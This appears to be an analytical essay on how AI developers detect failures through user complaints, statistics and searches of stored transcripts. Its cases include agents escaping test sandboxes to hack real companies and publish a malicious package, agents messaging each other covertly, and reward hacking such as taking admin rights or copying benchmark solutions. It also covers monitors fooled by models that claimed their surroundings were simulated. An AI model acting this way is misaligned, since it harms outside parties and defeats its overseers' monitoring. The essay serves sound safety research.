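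Anthropic identified the bug that produced foreign characters after eight days but took 30 days to fix the routing bug. A stray Thai character is easy for users to describe and for a program to detect, and Anthropic has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters. Bad routing only made answers worse, which is harder to describe or detect. The comparison is imperfect because the routing bug affected few requests for most of August, and Anthropic fixed it six days after it became widespread.

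In *Model output quality* (2025), a public notice dated September 9, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate two of the bugs. Figures such as 0.8% and 16% could not have come from complaints. Anthropic must have calculated them from metadata on which server handled each request, which it could count without reading any conversations.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

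In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because some users were waiting a very long time. Its planned evaluations had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company considered acceptable in exchange for faster answers. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. In this case Anthropic had measured the decline but misjudged how much users would mind.

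The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Once a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic didn't catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or its own use of the product. Many staff weren't using the public version, and even when staff tested public versions, an unrelated change in how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

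On April 16, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. An evaluation that could detect the problem therefore existed or was easy to build, but Anthropic had not used it when approving the change.

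Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic credited the solution to users who submitted feedback through the product or posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce.

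Some users investigated their own records. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis written by Claude and published by a programmer, covers 6,852 stored Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. It linked a decline in Claude Code's performance to a change in February after which Claude Code no longer showed the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team disputed this explanation in the discussion thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, writing that the change only hid the reasoning and did not affect how much the model reasoned.

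The programmer was right that Claude Code had got worse but may have been wrong about the reason. The programmer thought the decline had begun in February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic identified. There may have been another cause, or the work may have become harder. benvanik described January as the last good month, and full transcripts from then would have made it much easier to tell, but most of January's logs were gone and only summaries remained.

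### The four cases compared

| Case | What led to recognition | Delay | Planned monitoring | Records that explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Security alert on July 19, then matching credentials | 68 days from first message to alert; 9 from break-in to identifying OpenAI's agents | Chain-of-thought monitors not running; June 27 alert did not stop the test | Message board, transcripts, both companies' security records |
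| German wiki | Outside researchers' search of the web | 103 days from first post to publication | Moderator saw spam; OpenAI's monitoring unknown | Wiki posts, account names, network addresses |
| Serving bugs | User complaints | 8 to 30 days from each bug to its first fix | Evaluations not sensitive enough | User feedback, server metadata, history of changes |
| Claude Code | User complaints | 4 to 34 days from each change to its reversal or fix | Tests missed two changes and showed a slight decline for the third | User feedback, history of changes, new evaluations |

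The longest delays came after somebody had noticed something. OpenAI's staff saw the message board almost eight weeks before the July 19 alert, and the wiki's moderator deleted agents' posts three months before the researchers published their report. In both cases, nobody connected the odd observation to other facts that would have shown why it mattered, and more data would not necessarily have helped.

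### Turning scattered complaints into a statistical signal

Drug regulators also have to find real problems among thousands of scattered complaints. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to them, but the regulators often don't know how many people took each drug. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis described a simple method for such data, the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

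A developer could do the same with complaints about a product. The table uses invented numbers for the Claude Code bug that affected sessions after an hour's break:

| | Complaints about forgetfulness | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session had a break of over an hour | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Session had no such break | 85 | 1,615 | 1,700 |

proportional reporting ratio = (60 ÷ 300) ÷ (85 ÷ 1,700) = 20% ÷ 5% = 4

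Forgetfulness accounts for 60 of the 300 complaints from sessions with a long break, four times its share of complaints from other sessions. If breaks made no difference, about 22 of the 300 would concern forgetfulness. Evans, Waller and Davis suggested investigating when there are at least three reports, the ratio between the shares is at least 2, and chi-squared, a standard measure of departure from chance, is at least 4. These complaints meet all three thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 85.

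The developer needs to know which sessions had a break, but not how many did or how many users stayed silent. If only a tenth as many people had complained, in the same proportions, the ratio would still be 4. A complaint submitted in the product can carry a session identifier that links it to the session's metadata, whereas a post on social media usually can't. Anthropic had a problem of this kind when it struggled to match complaints to system changes in August 2025.

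Under-reporting distorts the ratio when people are more likely to report some problems than others. In the extreme case, users don't notice the failure, so analyzing complaints can't find it. With calculator hacking, for example, a user may have received the right number and had no reason to complain.

Publicity can create a signal where there is no fault. Suppose the bug didn't exist and only 15 of the 300 complaints from sessions with a break concerned forgetfulness, the same 5% as elsewhere. Then a popular post claims that Claude Code loses its memory after a break, and four times as many people with such sessions report the problem. Now 60 of 345 complaints concern forgetfulness, about 3.5 times the share elsewhere. An analyst can check for this by looking only at complaints made before the post. The risk is real for Claude Code because it is so widely discussed. The dispute was prominent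 enough that Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's response to the criticism.

Many other complaints can obscure a real signal, even when the same bug caused them. Anthropic believes that the bug behind the forgetfulness also made some users reach their usage limits sooner. If another 300 people with affected sessions had complained about those limits, forgetfulness would have gone from 60 of 300 complaints to 60 of 600, and the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 2.

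The method also needs a comparison group. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, most users kept the new setting, which left fewer unaffected users for comparison. An analyst could compare complaints with those from earlier weeks, but other things may have changed in the meantime. Even a reliable ratio would only show engineers which complaints to investigate. They would still need transcripts or a way to reproduce the fault to find out that Claude Code was discarding the model's reasoning.

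### Why known cases can't show how much stays hidden

These cases are known only because something made them visible, so they don't show that serious failures generally come to light within a few months. Suppose one developer has five novel failures and another has 400. If four come to light at each company, the public sees the same number of case studies from both, even though the first developer has missed 20% of its failures and the second has missed 99%.

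The failures that surface are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be easy to notice. An outage interrupts people's work, thousands of edits fill a wiki, and a programmer sees when code stops working. A model that subtly misleads people about a medical or legal question might cause no outage and few complaints. These cases therefore don't show that users are good at detecting failures in general.

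The delays in the table are misleading for a similar reason. The oldest of the four cases began in August 2025, so a failure that began then and takes two years to discover can't be among them yet. The true average delay could be much longer than the average in the table, even for failures that someone will eventually find.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. Companies often have no reason to publish a detailed account of a problem that a planned monitor caught early, so the four cases may make planned monitoring look less effective than it is.

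Later searches found more cases. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the German wiki data to an AI agent and had it search for similar names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing new sites. A volunteer group soon counted at least 14 sites with likely agent activity, and the original researchers added ten sites to their report. One of the researchers, Cormac Slade Byrd, told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period they had first described. Anthropic also searched stored transcripts of its own tests and found break-ins by its models. It reported that the earliest dated to April.

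Most of the newly found sites contained only a few posts. The volunteers could not trace most of them to a company, and much of the activity remains unconfirmed. Still, one would expect this pattern if the largest and most conspicuous cases are found first.

Ecologists compare two independent searches to estimate how many animals they have missed. If one search finds 10 sites, another finds 14 and seven appear in both, the estimated total is 10 × 14 ÷ 7 = 20. The method wouldn't work well here because the volunteers had used the first team's data to decide what to look for. They were more likely to find sites resembling those already known, which would make the estimate too low. Neither group could find failures that left no public trace. To estimate how many of those there are, a developer has to search its own records, including ones nobody has complained about.

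## Searching stored transcripts once there is a clue

A retrospective search is a search of a developer's stored records for something nobody was looking for when the system made them. A clue, such as a complaint, an odd transcript or another company's announcement, makes the search much easier because it suggests what the failure looks like in the records.

### From a clue to a list of cases

Suppose a programmer complains that a coding agent deleted a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The agent's developer wants to know how often this has happened and to whom.

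A search begins by turning the complaint into a query about something visible in the records. "The agent removed or disabled a failing test and then reported success" is a better query than "The agent cheated", which is too vague, because each part leaves a trace in the tool calls or the closing report. A query can also follow the complaint too closely. One that mentioned only deleted tests would miss an agent that rewrote a test so that it always passed.

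The developer then chooses the search frame, which is the set of records the search will cover. Here it might be the 2 million coding sessions since January, if they are still stored. The results apply only to those sessions, even if the search finds nothing.

Having a language model read 2 million long transcripts would be slow and expensive, so a cheap filter comes first. A simple program can pick out the sessions in which a test failed and the agent later changed a test file. The filter should be generous, since later stages can discard an innocent session but can't bring back a guilty one. A language model reads what passes the filter, and people check what the model flags. With invented numbers, the search might go like this:

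| Stage | Sessions left |
|---|---|
| Search frame | 2,000,000 |
| Passed by the filter | 40,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 300 |
| Confirmed by people | 120 |

The true number of cases is at least 120. The developer can estimate how many the filter dropped by having the model read a random sample of the 1,960,000 rejected sessions. One real case in a sample of 10,000 would suggest about 196 missed cases, more than the search found. Even if the sample contained no cases, the filter could plausibly have missed almost 600.

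Finally, the developer extends the search to earlier months, other products and related behaviour. Reading the confirmed cases often shows that the original query was too narrow.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests two days later, according to its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

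OpenAI's agents had got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic searched more broadly, for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The broader search turned out to be a good choice because a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Claude had not needed to break out, so a search for clever escapes might well have found nothing.

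Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. By July 24 it had found three incidents involving six runs, or 4.3 of every 100,000 runs searched. In all of them Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had built the environments.

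In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

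Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have worked. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned what had happened from its own transcripts.

Anthropic's routine monitoring had also missed the six runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and that evaluations built by outside partners were the largest gap. A random 5% sample, for example, would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six runs. But Anthropic had kept the unreviewed transcripts, so it could go back to them.

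All of these were tests in which Anthropic told the model to attack a computer and left off the safeguards that customers' models have, so the rate of 4.3 per 100,000 does not measure how often Claude breaks into systems in ordinary use.

### The runs that the search left out

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. Anthropic discovered this incident about seven months after it happened, compared with about three months for the earliest incidents in the July report, which dated from April.

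Anthropic says it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search was also limited to runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments were sealed, so a search limited by the same beliefs can easily miss the runs that matter most.

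Anthropic's next search depended much less on those beliefs. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A filter checked the transcripts themselves for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

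| | Transcripts | Runs in known incidents | Per 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July search | 141,006 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Wider search, whole frame | 481 million | 7 | 0.0015 |
| Wider search, after the filter | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.08 |

The rate for the whole frame is almost 3,000 times lower than in July, even though Anthropic had found one more bad run, because most of the added transcripts came from settings where a break-in was unlikely. A rate from a search like this means little without a description of the frame.

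The filter removed 98% of the transcripts. This made bad runs about 50 times more common among the rest, but still only one in every 1.3 million. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and they all came from one partner's environments, so other incidents may have been harder to find.

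The filter also limited which failures the search could detect. A filter for public addresses could miss something like the message board that OpenAI's agents built in Artifactory, which didn't need internet access. "Nothing else as severe" also doesn't rule out smaller problems. When Anthropic separately ran monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

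Limiting a search to a date range can exclude relevant transcripts, just as a wrong belief about which environments are sealed can. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of OpenAI's agents covered June 26 to July 13. That period included the attack on Hugging Face, but not the first message in May or the last six days of the agents' activity against OpenAI's own network. Under a later agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should make it easier to see how the behaviour developed.

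### How Google and Meta learned of their intrusions

Google and Meta models also broke into real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular. In May, Gemini models got into three companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google doesn't appear to have found this in its own logs. Google was told at the end of July (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Irregular says it informed Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic around then (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

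Meta's case is less clear because its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular but did not explain how Meta had learned of the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, so Meta may well have heard about the intrusion from Irregular too.

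Irregular's account is slightly hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, because Anthropic says it found its incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular on July 27. Both accounts could be true if Irregular checked its other customers' tests after hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic's search would then also have helped uncover the intrusions at Google and Meta, but the public dates don't show whether this happened.

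### When the model's own account is wrong

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After studying the transcripts further, Anthropic concluded that Claude tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

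The same mistake can spoil an automated search. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was an offline monitor that works much like the model-review stage of a search. Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts after the fact, and a second stage filters its flags. Another was the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user.

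| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor with chain of thought | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have caught the incident |
| Offline monitor without chain of thought | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Flagged nothing |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |

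The offline monitor would probably have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 kept writing in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated. Without the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions.

Hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor miss the research model's attack, because that model's actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, so it is not a general solution. The monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed, and wrote down, that it was harming a real company. A search could review each transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and follow up anything that either review flags. This would roughly double the amount of reviewing, but it would probably have caught all three incidents.

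Anthropic also showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but was much less likely to do so after hours of work on the task. A reviewing model that has just read the whole transcript may be misled in the same way, so there is good reason to have it judge some tool results without the rest of the transcript.

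Another experiment tested how much Mythos 5's stated belief about whether its target was real affected its actions. Anthropic reran the model from the point in the stored transcript just before it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still went outside its test environment in about 45%, the same as before. A search only for models knowingly attacking real systems would have sorted these runs by what the model wrote, which made little difference to what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

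Some monitors avoid being misled but are useless for searching. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which block customers from using Claude for hacking, flagged all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would therefore flag almost every run in a set of hacking exercises.

Where the harmful actions occur in a transcript also matters. The Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely has more than 2,000 actions, and for the first 1,800 or so the model attacked only its intended target. A reviewer that read only the beginning could easily miss the harmful actions that came later, and a summary that gave each part equal space could easily omit them.

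### OpenAI's review of past training runs

OpenAI had more success with chain of thought, because its agents often wrote openly about cheating. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of stored runs from training and evaluation. By then it knew what the behaviour looked like, and it adjusted its monitor to find more of it.

The search showed that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. They were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button for this. It found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly.

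OpenAI also measured how often agents sent each other unauthorised messages. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, so it alone would not have revealed the sharp rise in more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents. Both increases could be misleading, though, if the model became more open about its behaviour during training.

Metadata helped explain the behaviour. The agents were working on a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests that agents turned to the message board when they were stuck, possibly on tasks that were impossible.

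Anthropic found a similar pattern when it used the Mythos 5 incident as a clue to search training episodes for cases in which the model excused bad behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 25 of every 100,000 episodes and were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Some of those tasks were faulty, and the intended solution wasn't available.

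Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions. This is a serious objection to live monitoring, where too many false alarms can overwhelm the people on call. It matters less for a retrospective search, because investigators can spend weeks on the flagged runs, though the harm has already happened by then.

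Even so, people can't read everything. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the independent investigation at OpenAI, wrote that it was impossible to understand more than a thousand extremely long transcripts without relying heavily on AI. The agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones under investigation. If the analysis agents tended to accept bad excuses, as Anthropic's monitor did, the search would have the same weakness.

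### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The clearest example of a search through customer traffic involves a harmless fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them. The team found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

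OpenAI had text from before and after the launch, so it could immediately compute a baseline for a metric nobody would have set up in advance. A word count is also easy to run and exact, whereas a grader for "overfamiliar" would have been hard to run and uncertain. The team didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, staff and users noticed many more goblins in GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found a connection with a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The table applies those shares to an invented total of 300 mentions in a million responses:

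| Personality | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 200 | 800 |
| All others | 975,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 300 | 30 |

Goblins were about 78 times as common in responses from the Nerdy personality as in other responses, whatever the real total was. That difference is far too large to be due to chance in so much traffic. It was also evidence against the idea that the model was following an internet trend, which should have affected all personalities more evenly.

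The personality setting was the metadata field that made this possible. If OpenAI had stored only the users' messages and the model's answers, it could have counted mentions of goblins just as accurately, but it could not have directly grouped them by personality. A record of the system prompt would also have worked, since each personality has its own instructions. The Nerdy personality's instructions included being playful, which explained part of the habit.

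OpenAI suspected that training had amplified mentions of goblins and gremlins. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words made no difference to the score, this would happen in about half.

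This still didn't explain why a third of the mentions came from other personalities. OpenAI checked samples from different points in training and found that mentions of goblins had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The habit had apparently spread from the Nerdy setting to the rest. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced it.

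The team then searched the training data for GPT-5.5 and found more words to look for. Besides "goblin" and "gremlin", the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics. Most uses of "frog", which had also looked suspicious, turned out to be legitimate, so a filter that removed every animal would have thrown out good data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Mentions of goblins became more common again even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

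## Searching stored transcripts with no clue

OpenAI could count uses of "goblin" because a researcher had already noticed the word. Without a clue like that, software has to search the stored transcripts and propose patterns, and people then decide which patterns are failures. The methods differ mainly in how they reduce a huge number of transcripts to a list that a person can read.

### Summarising and grouping conversations

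Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe one example, Anthropic's Clio. First, a language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. A language model uses examples from each cluster to write its title and summary. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts browse on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

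To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what people talk about, but the test didn't involve misbehaviour by the model.

Clio has found abuse that could not be seen in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to obtain sexual role-play. Several such operations varied their wording enough to evade a simple text search.

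Anthropic also used Clio to look for gaps in its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for extremely violent and sexual novels, they flagged only 60% of conversations. They also wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. These errors all involved kinds of content that Anthropic already monitored, so they show that clustering can improve existing classifiers but not that it can find a new type of failure.

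Clio's results depend heavily on the question asked in the first step. If the question is what the user wanted, Clio summarises the rent calculation from the calculator-hacking example as "work out a rent increase" and groups it with thousands of honest calculations. Asking how the model got its answer, and how it described this to the user, would be more likely to set it apart. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

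### Comparing what groups of agents do

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that works on an agent's individual actions. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects. The tool places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together, and compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same test:

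density difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A high value marks something that one group does unusually often. A person then reads a few actions from that part of the map.

The researchers applied the tool to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through the project's history unusually often. The original code was still in that history, and the model was copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw in the benchmark before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

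Asking a language model whether anything looks wrong isn't enough. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar flaw, already known from another benchmark, in which an agent retrieved the solution from a project's history. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it.

In three tests, Hodoscope led a reviewer to the first confirmed case within about four actions on average. With random sampling, the reviewer would have needed about 6, 29 and 91 actions, respectively. But the method needs a suitable comparison group, and its advantage shrinks if every group misbehaves equally often. A single bad run may also not form a visible cluster.

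Descriptions found this way can also make a grader worse. When the researchers added six examples of cheating to graders' instructions, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of cheating runs instead of 36%, at a false-positive rate of 5%, but GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on those tricks. A developer should also test a revised grader on kinds of cheating not in the examples before replacing the old one.

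### Asking a model to describe the difference

A language model can also describe how two sets of texts differ. In an early version of this method, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, 2022) gave GPT-3 samples from both sets and had it complete a sentence about the difference. A smaller GPT-3 model's descriptions matched a human's only 7% of the time. A larger model, with extra training and a step that checked each proposed description against more texts, reached 76%.

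Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use this idea to compare a model before and after a change. They group prompts by topic and have both versions answer them. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. Another model then reads answers to new prompts, without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the proposed difference. The researchers keep the proposal if the scores separate the two versions better than chance.

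In a test of this method, one version of the model had secret instructions to adopt a persona, with 36 personas tried in turn. The method identified the persona in every run, and in 65% of the topics unrelated to the persona. However, such an instruction can affect almost every answer. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 is so rare that only about one in 140 samples of 20 answers would include a case.

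*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) defines two scores for a proposed difference between models. Frequency is the share of new answer pairs in which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the description correctly identifies the model. A rare but serious failure could have perfect accuracy and a frequency close to zero, so a developer who ranks proposed differences by frequency would put it near the bottom.

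### Comparing features from inside a model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to analyse texts without having a language model describe each one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as offensive language or a clarifying question. The researchers feed each text to a "reader" model and record which of about 61,500 labelled features become active. To compare two sets of texts, they subtract how often each feature appears in one from how often it appears in the other.

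The model that reads the texts doesn't have to be the one that wrote them, so a developer can use this method without stored activations. It cost one-eighth to one-half as much as having a language model compare the texts directly, partly because the same features can be reused for many comparisons.

Features can also reveal unexpected combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others explained baseball rules in slang. The features revealed these combinations, but a language model given the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

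The texts in these experiments had to be shorter than 2,048 tokens, but many agent transcripts are far longer. The method records only whether a concept appears anywhere in a text, not how two parts of the text relate, so it might well miss calculator hacking, where the tool call and the answer don't match.

### Letting a model name the failures

A more direct method is to have a language model read each transcript and describe anything that went wrong. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4-nano looked for failures such as ignoring part of an instruction or breaking a formatting rule, and gave each one a short label. A text search wouldn't find these failures, because no particular word marks them.

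The labels then have to be grouped into types, and there is no single right way to do this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,001 real coding sessions, of which 1,033 had low success scores. A model described the failures in the low-scoring sessions, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions into 538 types, which is fewer than two sessions per type. A coarser grouping would have produced fewer types and made new ones seem rarer.

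With this grouping, the first session a tester drew had about a 15% chance of showing a failure. The tester needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure. Li and colleagues warn that no amount of sampling can limit the harm from extremely rare but extremely severe failures.

The descriptions can also be wrong. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) notes that models may give plausible but incorrect explanations of a failure. If a model repeats a wrong explanation, the result can look like a coherent cluster.

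### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Stored transcripts can also help a developer find failures in a model it hasn't released yet. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues cut off each stored conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds any important ones to its list of categories, and graders estimate how common each category will be. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

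Suppose a user asked GPT-5 about a rent increase and it simply calculated the answer. The stored transcript contains no failure. But if developers ask GPT-5.1 the same question before release and it uses its browser as a calculator, they can see the failure then.

Replays also look like real use, which matters because models may behave differently when they detect a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations.

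The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers know of only one significant new type of misalignment in that traffic, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, and they report that their audit would have found it before release.

This result is encouraging, but it was retrospective and involved one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. The comparison would not include any new failures that both the audit and OpenAI's staff missed.

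For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new type of misalignment. The researchers took this as support for their prediction that no new type would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns. That conclusion assumes the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times in the sample. One success with a common behaviour isn't enough to establish this, and the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and the project history shows that a model can examine a failure and classify it as normal.

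### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had caused trouble before. Among categories of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The existing tests were right in 7 of 13 (54%), about the same as random guessing.

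However, a developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much, and across all 20 categories the simulation did no better than GPT-5.2's old rates. The researchers had also improved their method and revised the forecasts after the release. They hadn't yet looked at the results, so the test was still fair, but OpenAI didn't have the final forecasts when it decided to release the model.

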